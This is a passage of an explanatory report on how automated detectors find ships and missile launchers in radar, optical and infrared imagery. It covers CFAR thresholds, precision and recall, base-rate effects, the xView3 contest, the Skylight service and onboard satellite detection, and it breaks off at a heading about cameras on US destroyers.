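# Automated detection of ships and missile launchers in images: error rates, deception and testing before military use

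## How a detector finds ships and launchers, and how its errors are counted

Automated target detection uses software to find particular kinds of object in images and report where they are. Navies, coast guards and military targeting staffs use it to look for ships and for mobile launchers, vehicles that carry, raise and fire missiles and can drive away between shots. Much of its appeal is speed. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024) mapped industrial activity in the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They searched two petabytes of satellite images, far more than a staff of analysts could look through by eye.

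Detection, classification and identification are separate tasks, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. Detection means finding an object. Classification means naming its type, such as cargo ship or destroyer. Identification means establishing which ship it is, or whose side it is on. An error rate for detection is almost useless for judging identification, though people often quote it as if it covered both. Armed forces keep most of their error rates secret, so most of the figures that outsiders can check come from fisheries monitoring and academic tests.

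### What each kind of image leaves out

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they are useless at night and under thick cloud. Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues (2026), in *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain*, tested software that looks for the same ships in two images. The small satellite CogniSAT-6 took the images of Port Said, Egypt, two days apart. Cloud covered most of the 30 ships the software should have matched, and it matched 9. It made 11 matches in total, and ships' radio broadcasts confirmed 9 of them, so the cloud mostly caused misses rather than false matches.

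Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) is radar on a moving platform that builds an image from echoes, by day or night and through cloud. Paolo and colleagues used the Sentinel-1 satellites, which resolve about 20 metres, and missed most vessels shorter than 15 metres. Wooden and fibreglass boats reflect less than steel ones. Rough water returns a stronger echo, which can hide a small boat, and a ship end-on to the radar appears fainter than one broadside. Even together, two satellites imaged a given stretch of coast only about every six days.

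A launcher about as long as a heavy lorry would fill roughly one Sentinel-1 pixel, so a radar search for vehicles needs much finer images. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the main public collections of real radar images of vehicles, which were taken from aircraft and resolve 10 to 30 centimetres. Vehicles on land can be hard to identify even in images this fine. Tall objects appear to lean towards the radar and cast shadows behind them, and trees and camouflage hide vehicles. Even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echo, so the same launcher may look quite different on the next pass.

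Drone video shows movement, but it also brings reflections, small targets and a moving camera. Moving ships in the video leave wakes, and *Hull First, Wake Second* (2026) examines whether a detector's confidence comes from the hull or the wake. A detector that relies on wakes could miss a ship at anchor. With cameras on ships and on shore, methods that pick out whatever moves against the background also pick out waves and churned water. *Robust Ship Detection and Tracking Using Modified ViBe and Backwash Cancellation Algorithm* (2026) adds a step to remove these. Infrared cameras record heat and so work in the dark, but ripples, clouds and wakes still cause false and missed detections, according to the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026).

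Software cannot reliably read a ship's name from any of these images, so analysts use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity and position. The International Maritime Organization (IMO, the UN's shipping agency) sets out the rules in *AIS transponders*. They require AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and all passenger ships. Crews must keep it running except where international rules protect navigational information, and a ship's flag state may grant exemptions. Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System* (2024), the broadcast also includes the ship's type, length and beam, so an analyst can compare the broadcast length with the one in the image.

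A dark vessel is a ship that does not appear in AIS or other tracking systems. Paolo and colleagues found that 72–76% of the world's industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, along with 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Some crews switch the transmitter off to hide illegal work. Others are not required to carry one, or sail where satellites receive the signal poorly. The share of dark activity also varies by region. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) estimated that it was about 35% of longline fishing activity north of Madagascar and 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands. Being dark is close to normal in some waters and is therefore weak evidence of hostile intent.

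### From pixels to a report

A radar image of a strait is a grid of numbers, one per pixel, each giving the strength of the echo from one patch of water. Steel hulls are bright, but reporting every pixel above a fixed brightness fails when the wind picks up, because rough water is brighter than calm water.

The constant-false-alarm-rate method (CFAR), for decades the standard in radar ship detection, sets a fresh limit at every pixel from the water around it. In its simplest form, which *StreamAZ* (2026) still uses to find vessels, the software averages the neighbouring pixels and multiplies the average by a fixed factor. Engineers choose that factor to give a set rate of false alarms, meaning pixels of empty sea that pass the test. Paolo and colleagues used a version that also takes account of how much the water varies. It flags a pixel when

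x > μ + nσ

where x is the pixel's brightness, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a square ring of background around it, and n sets how strict the test is. They had to use values of n from 14 to 24, depending on the satellite and the period, because the character of the images drifted over the years. They tuned each value so that the method caught about 60% of vessels 15 to 20 metres long.

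Those limits are so strict because a scene contains so many pixels. Kononov (2025), in *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR*, works through a scene of 25 by 400 kilometres, which at fine resolution holds a billion pixels. To keep the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the scene to 1 in 100,000, the chance at each pixel has to be 1 in 100 trillion. In Kononov's model, a pixel then has to be about 32 times as strong as the average noise to pass. The method then requires several bright pixels inside a ship-sized window. If one bright pixel out of ten were enough, the software would find 99% of ships even when each ship pixel passed only 37% of the time, but it would also produce about ten times as many false alarms.

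Kononov assumes that the receiver's own electronic noise is the only interference. Real backgrounds also contain clutter, meaning anything that resembles a target, such as waves, rocks, piers and, in optical images, sun glint. CFAR holds its set false-alarm rate only where the surroundings follow the statistics it assumes, and Zhou and colleagues describe how those assumptions fail in crowded harbours, at the edges of towns and in mountains. A wide ring takes in two kinds of surface, while a narrow one holds too few pixels for a stable estimate. *PASTE* (2026) also describes CFAR as effective over uniform backgrounds and prone to false alarms over complex ones. Complex backgrounds are a nuisance for ship detection near the coast, but they are the normal setting for launcher detection because launchers are rarely parked on uniform ground.

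A neural network learns to find ships from examples instead of following a written rule about brightness. Engineers show it thousands of images in which people have marked the ships, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal weights until its output agrees with the marks. The network can use shape, texture and surroundings. According to *HARBOR* (2026), such methods have brought notable gains in finding ships in large radar collections.

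The network processes the image of our strait in steps. Many designs lay a dense set of candidate boxes over the image, in various sizes and proportions. Some designs first pick out promising regions and then examine them more closely, which tends to be more accurate but slower, while others do everything in one pass. Each surviving box gets a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software discards duplicate boxes around the same object and reports those that score above a set threshold. The operator sees only a short list of positions, types and scores, so if the threshold is 0.50, a box scored 0.49 does not appear.

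The two methods can also be combined. Paolo and colleagues used CFAR to find bright spots, cut a small tile around each one, and used a network to estimate whether the tile contained a real object and, if so, its length.

A detector that learns from examples depends on how closely the images it meets in use resemble them. Distribution shift is a difference between the training images and those met in use, such as a new sensor, a different viewing angle or an unfamiliar coast. Zhou and colleagues point to MSTAR, a collection of military vehicle images from the 1990s, on which recent methods score so highly that it can hardly be used to compare them. Models trained under its standard conditions often do worse when the angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor changes. For ships, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) tests six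 pretrained models within one collection, across collections, and on ship types missing from the training data. According to the paper, the behaviour of such models under realistic shift is not yet well understood.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

To score a detector, testers compare its reports with a list of what was really there. A common rule counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. Each object then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are real targets that the system reported, and false negatives (FN) are real targets that it missed. False positives (FP) are reports of a target where there was none, or of a hostile target where the object was harmless. True negatives (TN) are harmless objects that it rightly left alone. The usual measures follow:

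- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the system reports
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are correct
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless objects that it reports as targets
- F1 score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which runs from 0 to 1

Suppose a test contains 1,000 ships and 9,000 pieces of clutter. The invented figures below show one detector at three thresholds.

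| Threshold | Ships found | Clutter reported as ships | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 950 | 600 | 95% | 61% | 6.7% | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 180 | 90% | 83% | 2.0% | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 700 | 18 | 70% | 97% | 0.2% | 0.81 |

The rows show the same detector at different thresholds, and each change in threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row has the best F1, but F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and few users do. A rescue service looking for a missing boat might well choose 0.3. A staff choosing targets has reason to set the threshold higher, given what has happened when warships fired on the wrong object. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025), a study in the law of war, describes a hypothetical system with a strict standard, whose reports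 are right 99 times in 100 but which misses half of the real targets. Relaxing the standard finds more of the targets but also puts more civilians on the list. Wolf treats this as a choice for the commander to weigh, and it should be, because it can otherwise be left to a default setting in the software without anyone noticing.

These measures are hard to obtain at sea. Paolo and colleagues estimated recall from ships whose AIS position was known within two minutes of the image. Their detector found more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres and around 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres. Recall fell steeply for smaller vessels and was lower where ships lay within a kilometre of each other. All these ships were broadcasting their positions, so they were not trying to hide. Recall could be a good deal lower for small wooden boats that don't broadcast, and AIS data can't be used to measure the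 difference.

False positives are even harder to count, because nobody has a list of the places where there was no ship, and open water does not divide into a natural number of "harmless objects". Paolo and colleagues counted by area instead. In remote waters with little known traffic, they found 5.4 unexplained detections per 10,000 square kilometres and treated all of them as false to get an upper limit. They report a false-positive rate of about 2%, but this appears to be a share of the system's detections, which would make it a measure of precision. Wolf's article also uses "rate of false positives" in two senses, first for the share of non-targets wrongly classified as targets and later for the share of proposed targets that are wrong. When targets are rare, the first can be 2% and the second 92% for the same system.

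### A rock, a fishing boat and the wrong building

"False positive" also covers different kinds of mistakes. One is a failure of detection, such as reporting a rock as a ship. In radar images, sea ice and cars can also be mistaken for ships. Radar misplaces objects that move towards or away from it, so a car at motorway speed can appear more than a kilometre from its road, sometimes on the water. Paolo and colleagues excluded the places where such cars would appear, which removed about 1% of all detections. They also removed some 120,000 radar "ghosts", faint copies of bright ships a few kilometres from the originals. These errors waste time, but a second look usually reveals them.

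When a system reports a fishing boat as hostile, a second look may not help. The system has found a real boat and drawn the box around it correctly, so every detection score counts the result as a success. The error is in classification or identification. Allegiance is not visible in an image, so a system has to infer it from what Wolf calls proxy features, signs that tend to go with being a lawful target but do not make someone one. A uniform is a good proxy, but many others are weak. Paolo and colleagues used proxies for a peaceful purpose, to separate fishing vessels from other vessels. Their network did not use a picture of the ship. It used the ship's estimated length and maps of the surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port and other traffic, and it was right 90.5% of the time in testing. They expected it to mislabel some pleasure craft near cities in wealthy countries,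 because small fishing boats go to the same places. A system that judged hostility this way could make the same error with any harmless boat in a suspicious place.

A strike can hit the wrong object even after all of this has gone right. During the Kosovo war, an attack hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Wolf recounts that those responsible had mistaken the embassy for a different building, and that nobody had decided it was a lawful target. A detector's precision and recall do not measure this kind of error, because it occurs in matching an approved target to a set of coordinates.

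Castro Traba and colleagues measured a harmless version of this problem. Their software treated two detections as the same ship if their size and position agreed. In one pair of images, 92% of its matches were right by that standard, but AIS confirmed only 42% as the same ship. Some vessels were not broadcasting and so could not be checked, but the main reason was that ships of the same type and size use the same anchorages. Matching by size and position alone is useful for surveillance, and the software found a dark vessel again off Dakar this way, but it is not enough for deciding which ship to hit.

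### Why most reports of a rare target are wrong

The middle row of the table had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%, which gave a precision of 83%. If the system identifies hostile vessels at the same two rates, and 20 of the 10,000 vessels in an area are hostile, it reports 18 of the 20. It also reports 2% of the 9,980 harmless vessels, or about 200. An operator therefore sees about 218 reports, of which 18 are correct. Precision falls to about 8%, even though the detector's recall and false-positive rate have not changed.

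What changed is the base rate, the share of targets among everything the system examines. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general formula, which follows from Bayes' theorem:

precision = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is the base rate, s is recall and q is the false-positive rate. When targets are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so even with a small q, false positives can far outnumber true positives. If half the vessels were hostile, the same detector would have a precision of 98%. A result from a test set with many targets can therefore badly mislead a user at sea. The ROC curve, a popular way to present results, plots recall against false-positive rate as the threshold changes. It does not reveal this problem because, as *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes, ROC summaries do not change with the base rate, unlike summaries built on precision.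 The network that Paolo and colleagues used to remove false detections scored an F1 of 0.97, but on a test set they had assembled themselves, with its own mix of ships and clutter.

The base rate affects the results even when it is unknown. To turn their network's scores into probabilities, Paolo and colleagues had to assume a ratio of fishing to other vessels. When they assumed that two thirds were fishing vessels, the network labelled 77% of the untracked ships as fishing, compared with 63% of the ships in the same images when they assumed one third.

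People are poor at this reasoning. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) discusses base-rate neglect, the habit of judging a positive result by the quality of the test and forgetting how rare the condition is. In its breast cancer screening example, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test finds 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer. An officer who hears that a system "catches 90% of hostile ships and is wrong about only 2% of the others" is likely to trust a report far too much for the same reason.

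One remedy is to ask a second sensor. Suppose an infrared camera has the same rates as the radar, and the system reports a vessel as hostile only if both agree. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both will wrongly report 2% of 2% of the harmless vessels, or about 4. Both will find about 16 of the 20 hostile ones. Precision jumps to about 80%, at the cost of roughly two more missed ships. (Acting on a report from either sensor would do the reverse. It would find nearly all 20 and raise the false reports to about 395.)

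The 80% precision depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If both fail on exactly the same vessels, the second sensor adds nothing, leaving 18 correct reports and 200 false ones, a precision of 8%. Even if both sensors misidentify only 20 of the 200 wrongly reported vessels for some common reason, and all other errors stay independent, about 23 false reports get through instead of 4, and precision drops to about 41%.

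Two systems can make the same error for the same reason. A trawler with the length and outline of a patrol boat can be mistaken for one in both radar and infrared images. Two networks trained on the same labelled ships may share the same gaps, and two systems that treat AIS silence as suspicious will both flag the same fishing boat when it isn't transmitting. Each sensor's separate error rate, however carefully measured, cannot show how often such shared errors happen. Testers have to run both sensors on the same vessels and count the vessels that both misidentify.

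## Ships in satellite images: the xView3 contest and the Skylight service

Much of the public evidence on how often detectors make errors when looking for ships from space comes from xView3, a contest that ran from August to November 2021. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the US armed forces, organised it with Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that maps fishing by satellite. Five winners shared $150,000 and had to publish their code (Global Fishing Watch, 2022). The partners aimed to catch illegal fishing, but they also planned to feed the models' output into SeaVision and Proteus, two US Navy systems for tracking traffic at sea. This plan doesn't show how well the models worked in use, so the contest scores have to serve as a substitute.

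### Who decided what was a ship

The organisers assembled 991 images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites, each about 29,400 by 24,400 pixels. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports 243,018 labelled objects in these images, including fixed structures such as wind turbines, oil platforms and fish farms. The boxes around the objects cover only 0.005% of the pixels.

Dark vessels don't broadcast on AIS, so the organisers labelled the images in two ways. Global Fishing Watch's software picked out bright spots with CFAR and a neural network, then matched them to AIS broadcasts. A ship rarely broadcasts at the moment the satellite passes, so the software used the ship's positions before and after the image to estimate which spot it was. Separately, professional labellers marked objects in 437 of the images and rated their confidence from "absolutely sure" to "mostly guessing".

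A vessel got a high-confidence label if both the software and the labellers found it. If only one of them found it, the label was medium, or low if a labeller was guessing. Only 20% of the vessel labels were high confidence, while 56% were medium and 24% were low.

Competitors received 554 images for training and 50 for checking their models. A public leaderboard used another 150, and the organisers kept 237 for the final ranking. Models had to process a full image in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor, because fisheries agencies have little computing power and need quick results.

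The final score multiplied detection over whole images by an average of the other tasks:

score = F_all × (1 + F_shore + F_vessel + F_fishing + L) / 5

F_all is the F1 score for finding any labelled object, ship or structure, and F_shore is the same within two kilometres of the shore. F_vessel and F_fishing are F1 scores for telling vessels from structures and fishing vessels from others. L is one minus the average relative error in length. The results on the held-out images were:

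| Entry | Final score | F1, all objects | F1, within 2 km of shore | F1, vessel or structure | F1, fishing or not | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. BloodAxe | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2. selim_sef | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 3. Tumen | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 4. Skylight | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 5. Kohei | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
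| Reference model | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.39 | none |

The winner's final score was three times as high as that of the government's reference model, as Global Fishing Watch told the press. But the organisers built the reference model as a starting point and made no real attempt to have it estimate length. On detection alone, the winner scored 0.77 and the reference model 0.43, which is still a large difference.

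The fishing scores do not measure how well the models could tell dark fishing boats from other dark ships, even though the contest was about dark vessels. The organisers took the fishing labels from AIS data, so only about 17% of the held-out objects had one, and all of those were ships that broadcast.

### Why the shore is harder

An F1 score is easier to picture as a number of mistakes. Rearranging the formula gives

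(false positives + missed targets) / correct reports = 2(1 − F1) / F1

The winner's F1 scores imply about 0.6 mistakes per correct report over whole images and 1.8 within two kilometres of the shore, where the reference model made more than 13 per correct report. F1 does not show how many of the mistakes were false reports and how many were missed ships.

In a Sentinel-1 image, a small boat, a rock and the end of a pier each appear as a few bright pixels. Paolo, Lin and colleagues show a stretch of north-west Iceland where many rocks could pass for vessels. Ships are also packed more closely near land. The radar pulse can bounce off land or a structure as well as the hull, which leaves false marks in the image. Bridges and harbour walls also produce bright echoes.

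The scoring rules gave competitors little reason to work on detecting ships near shore. Raising the winner's near-shore F1 by 0.1 would have added about 0.015 to its final score, while the same gain over whole images would have added 0.08. None of the competitors developed a method specifically for shorelines.

The training labels probably worsened detection close to shore. They all came from Global Fishing Watch's software, which had trouble finding vessels there, whereas the test labels also included vessels that people had found. Some real ships near the coast therefore had no label in training, and a network that detected one would have had it counted as an error, even though such ships were targets in the test.

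The position of the coastline affects the results. Detection software uses a land mask, a map of the pixels it should ignore. In *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved*, Global Fishing Watch (2026) describes replacing its own mask without changing the detector. The new mask added only 0.15–0.25% to the area searched each day, but 2.1–2.9% to the number of vessel detections. The added water held roughly ten times as many detections per square kilometre as the average. Some of these are ships that the old mask hid, and others may be rocks. Elsewhere, the new mask removed 1.7–2.1% of detections, again mainly near shore.

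### Uncertain labels and missing coasts

Wrong labels lower even a perfect detector's score. Suppose an image contains 100 ships, and the labellers mark 90 of them and also mark 10 rocks as ships. A detector that reports exactly the 100 ships matches 90 labels, so its precision and recall are both 90%, and its F1 is 0.90 instead of 1. A detector that repeats the labellers' mistakes scores higher. More than half of the xView3 vessel labels were medium confidence, and people and software disagreed on many of those. Some of the winner's answers that were scored as errors may therefore have been correct.

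Omitting faint ships has the opposite effect. The organisers excluded low-confidence labels from the ground truth for the ranking, which removed nearly a quarter of the labelled vessels, presumably including many of the faintest. Ships that neither the software nor the labellers noticed are also missing. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how well the software detects the boats that are hardest to see, which are the ones a crew that wants to hide would choose.

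The images also came from a small part of the world. Training covered the Bay of Biscay, Norwegian waters, the Adriatic, the Gulf of Guinea and Iceland. The organisers favoured Europe because Sentinel-1 passes over it often and many ships there broadcast on AIS, which makes labelling easier. The Bay of Biscay supplied 315 of the 554 training images and none of the held-out ones. Every held-out image came from an area that was also in the training set, so even the score of 0.53 was for coasts represented in the training data. A test on other coasts would be harder.

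The xView3 contest included no images from the Persian Gulf, the Black Sea or the South China Sea. Paolo and colleagues' later world map showed much of the untracked industrial fishing around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa, and of these the contest covered only West Africa. Among the areas it did cover, small vessels were harder to find in the Adriatic, perhaps because more boats there are not made of metal.

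### What has improved since 2021

These scores are five years old, and detectors have improved since. The organisers did not release the held-out images, so later results come from other tests and can't be compared directly with those in the table.

Roth and Wagner (2026), in *SAR-VesselBench*, a course project at Johns Hopkins University, trained 32 detectors on up to 111 of the released xView3 images. The best reached an F1 of 0.90 on 16 test images. All 16 showed regions near the training images, and the project gives no separate near-shore score. The results also show that scoring a detector on the images used to choose its threshold can overstate its performance. Roth and Wagner chose each detector's threshold on one set of images, then scored it once on the test set. Among the eight detectors trained on all 111 images, F1 was 0.04 to 0.09 lower on the test set, and the best design changed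 in one of the two detector families.

In *Multi-Source Remote Sensing for Maritime Security*, Chiappini, Galdelli and colleagues (2026) looked for small fishing boats within three nautical miles of two stretches of Italy's Adriatic coast. Their most balanced model had a precision of 81% and a recall of 85%, for an F1 score of 0.83. By the formula above, that F1 score means about 0.4 mistakes per correct report, compared with 1.8 for the 2021 winner.

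Much of the gap could come from how the detector was tested. Chiappini and colleagues used optical images, and 70% of the boats they labelled were in commercial images with pixels of about three metres. All the images were cloud-free and came from one summer. The researchers also kept only the tiles that seemed to contain vessels, which left out long stretches of rocky, empty coast where a detector could raise false alarms. That choice affects recall less, so the 85% recall is better evidence than the 81%. The result shows that small boats near land can be found in sharp images on a clear day, but not that radar can now find them at night or through cloud.

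Image resolution affects accuracy offshore too. In *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets*, Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on radar images with pixels of 0.5 to 3 metres, and it scored an F1 of 0.86 on them. On their own images with 10-metre pixels, it scored 0.80, and its average error in estimating ship length rose from 8% to 18%.

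### Skylight, a service in daily use

Skylight, whose entry came fourth in xView3, is a free ship-monitoring service for coast guards, fisheries agencies and conservation groups. The Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit in Seattle, runs it. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes the service's models. By the time the paper was updated, 308 organisations in more than 60 countries were using Skylight. DIU helped to pay for the models, and two of the people who labelled the images came from the Ghana Navy.

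Skylight uses radar images from Sentinel-1, optical images from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, and images of lights at night from a sensor called VIIRS. A VIIRS pixel is 750 metres wide, so a lit vessel appears only as a bright dot.

| Satellite | Images | F1 in development | Precision in a later audit | Detections in one week, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 | radar | 0.83 | 84% (2023) | 54,713 |
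| Sentinel-2 | optical | 0.81 | 86.6% (April 2025) | 62,438 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | optical | 0.76 for the detector alone | 88% (February 2025) | 32,214 |
| VIIRS | night lights | above 0.90 | none | 95,764 |

The radar precision comes from Skylight's user help page *Satellite Radar*, and the two optical precisions come from its help page *Optical Imagery*. The night-light figure, from Skylight's *Protecting marine life with AI*, is the highest in the table, but there is little evidence for it because Beukema and colleagues had no large labelled set of VIIRS images to test against.

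Skylight does not publish recall for these audits. Precision is much easier to check, because a reviewer can look at each reported object and decide whether it is a ship. To measure recall, someone has to search the rest of the ocean for ships the software missed. Combining the audited precision with the F1 from development would imply a recall of about 81% for Sentinel-1 and 76% for Sentinel-2. These are rough guesses, because the precision and F1 figures for each satellite came from different images. For comparison, Planet, which sells satellite images, reports 89% precision and 84% recall for its own ship detector in its *Technical Specification*.

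If precision was in the high eighties in that week of April 2025, as in the audits, roughly 21,000 of the 149,000 radar and optical detections were not ships. Precision could now be better or worse, because Skylight upgraded its Sentinel-1 model in June 2026 and its Landsat model in September 2026, after all of these audits, according to its *Release Notes*.

### Whitecaps, icebergs and moonlit cloud

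Whitecaps, small icebergs and rocky islets are the usual false positives in radar and optical images. Skylight's *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections* also lists wisps of cloud, sun glint, patches of plankton and aircraft. Aircraft appear as separate red, green and blue shapes because the sensor records the colours at slightly different moments. A person can usually recognise these false positives at a glance, so Skylight shows users a small picture of every detection.

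In night-light images, lightning, gas flares and the aurora can be mistaken for ships. The biggest difficulty is moonlight reflected from cloud, according to Skylight's *Night Lights*, which advises analysts to take extra care around a full moon. Beukema and colleagues learned of some causes of error only after the models were released: the aurora for the night-light model, new wind turbines in the North Sea for the radar model, and floating sargassum weed in the Caribbean for the Sentinel-2 model.

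Skylight removes many of these errors with filters. Its radar model compares each new image with older ones of the same place, so it learns to ignore objects that never move. Other software deletes detections that coincide with known platforms and wind turbines, or with land on a detailed coastal map. For night lights, Skylight leaves out detections under cloud when moonlight could have caused them. An early version of the Sentinel-2 service skipped images that were at least 30% cloud. Skylight's *Machine Learning Model* describes a version with a strict threshold, in which users saw only radar detections that scored above 0.9.

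Each of these steps can also remove a real ship. A boat tied up at an oil platform is in the same place as the platform, and one that stays at anchor from one satellite pass to the next may look like a rock. Beukema and colleagues openly accept such losses, putting precision before recall wherever the two conflict, because their users have too little fuel to chase ships that don't exist.

### Whether a navy could choose precision

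The choice makes sense for a fisheries patrol. A false positive sends the patrol on a wasted trip, while a missed boat takes some fish and may turn up in next week's images. A navy watching for an attack could lose a ship if it misses a boat. When a navy is choosing a target, the greater danger is a false positive, which could lead it to kill a fishing crew. One threshold can't serve both purposes, so the navy could use a low threshold for searching and a much higher standard before firing, but it would need people or other sensors to examine the extra reports in between.

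A higher threshold would not help with identification, because a trawler can score 0.99 as a vessel. Skylight's 84% figure covers vessels of any kind, so if 1 vessel in 500 is hostile, fewer than 2 reports in 1,000 concern a hostile ship.

Filters are also riskier against a military opponent. Fishing crews may not know or care how Skylight's software works, but a navy would study it. A commander who knows that the other side deletes detections beside oil platforms has a good reason to keep boats there. Skylight's code is public. Beukema and colleagues acknowledge that someone could misuse the models, but decided that openness was worth the risk. A military service could keep its filters secret, although an opponent might well guess that they remove detections near platforms and rocks.

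A military user could reasonably put precision first when deciding whether to shoot, provided it measured precision for hostile ships and not just for ships in general. Putting precision first would be dangerous for search and warning, particularly if the user had not measured recall for boats that are trying to hide.

### Detection aboard the satellite

Skylight's radar detections reach users three to six hours after the satellite takes the image. In that time a ship moving at 15 knots travels 45 to 90 nautical miles, so a patrol can use a detection to decide where to start looking, but not to aim a weapon at a moving ship. Most of the delay comes from getting the image to the ground. Running the detector on the satellite avoids much of that delay, because the satellite needs to send only a short list of positions.

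Small neural networks can detect ships accurately in favourable conditions. *Lightweight CNNs for Embedded SAR Ship Target Detection and Classification* (2025) tests one that runs on a reprogrammable chip and works on raw radar data that has not been processed into an image. It achieved F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97 on two test images. Those images contained 155 ships in total, and all 12 images in the dataset, including those used for training, showed the port of São Paulo. The scores are far higher than those in xView3, probably largely because the test was easier.

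In their November 2026 study, Castro Traba and colleagues ran the software in orbit on CogniSAT-6, the small optical satellite that photographed Port Said through cloud. The satellite processed three pairs of images with 242 vessel data points, and the team checked the method on the ground with seven more pairs. The software considers only ships at least 60 metres long. It matches them by size and position, works out the overall shift between the two images, and discards any match in which the ships remain more than a kilometre apart or differ by more than 20% in size.

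The study scores a match as "valid" if size and position agree within those limits, and as "real" if AIS confirms that it is the same ship. For valid matches, precision and recall both exceeded 0.8 in nine of the ten pairs. For real matches, precision ranged from 0.33 to 1 where AIS data were available.

The valid score is generous because it is based on the same rule the software uses to make matches. Castro Traba and colleagues reason that the satellite provides only size and position, so expecting more is unfair. That is a fair test of whether the program works as designed, but in a crowded anchorage the software will match two different tankers if one leaves and a similar one takes its place.

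On the second pass, the satellite sends down data only on the ships it could not match, to save bandwidth. The replacement tanker would therefore not be in the report, and an analyst would conclude that nothing had changed. Neither set of scores measures how many ships the onboard detector missed. The matching also depends on knowing exactly where the camera was pointing. For one pair of Port Said images, a pointing error initially reduced precision and recall to zero. The published scores for that pair come from a rerun without the filter that had failed.

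### What a missing AIS signal can show

Some dark vessels are missing from AIS data for innocent reasons, such as being exempt or sailing where reception is poor. *Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) adds broken equipment and bad weather. The paper's own system is a software prototype without a measured accuracy, but these explanations do not depend on how well it works.

AIS data can arrive after the satellite image does, so since April 2025 Skylight has repeated its matching every three hours instead of once a day. A ship with no AIS match in the morning could be identified by the afternoon.

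False positives also concentrate among the dark detections, because a whitecap mistaken for a ship has no AIS signal to match. At Skylight's precision of 84%, 1,000 radar detections would include 840 ships and 160 false positives. If half of the ships are broadcasting, the software matches 420 detections to AIS and leaves 580 without a signal, including all 160 false positives. Precision among these "dark vessels", the detections that people most want to act on, is therefore only 72%, compared with 84% overall.

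The next step is to establish whether the real ships had to broadcast. The international rules depend partly on gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, which a satellite can't measure directly. Paltrinieri and colleagues estimated it from length, width and type. Their estimates were wrong by 14% on average when they used the true dimensions, and by 58% when they used dimensions that the detector had estimated from 10-metre radar images. An error of 58% could make a 400-ton ship on an international voyage, which must broadcast, look like a 170-ton ship, which need not. It could also make an exempt boat look as if it should be broadcasting.

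Even a ship that has switched off its transmitter without permission may be hiding from a fisheries inspector or a rival crew. How much its silence should count as evidence of hostility depends on how many harmless ships nearby are silent too. By Bayes' theorem,

odds after silence = odds before × (share of hostile ships that are silent / share of harmless ships that are silent)

In the worst case, all 20 hostile ships in the earlier example of 10,000 ships are silent. If 10% of the harmless ships are also silent, about the share that Kroodsma and colleagues found in longline fishing near French Polynesia, there are 998 silent harmless ships, and 2% of all silent ships are hostile. If 75% of the harmless ships are silent, close to the share of the world's industrial fishing vessels that public systems don't track, the figure drops to 0.3%, barely above the 0.2% before anyone checked AIS.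 A signal doesn't prove that a ship is harmless either, since crews can broadcast false positions.

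## Cameras on warships and uncrewed boats

Skylight's radar detections are hours old by the time a patrol receives them. Software using a camera on the patrol ship can show the crew a detection in a fraction of a second, and the US Navy is now buying such software. On 22 October 2026 the Californian company Applied Intuition, which also works on driverless cars, announced a production contract to put its Intelligent Perception System (IPS) on five Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The Navy has not named the ships, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy fields Applied Intuition AI on 5 Burke destroyers*, which cites a Breaking Defense report that the contract is worth $25 million.

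### What the destroyers will carry

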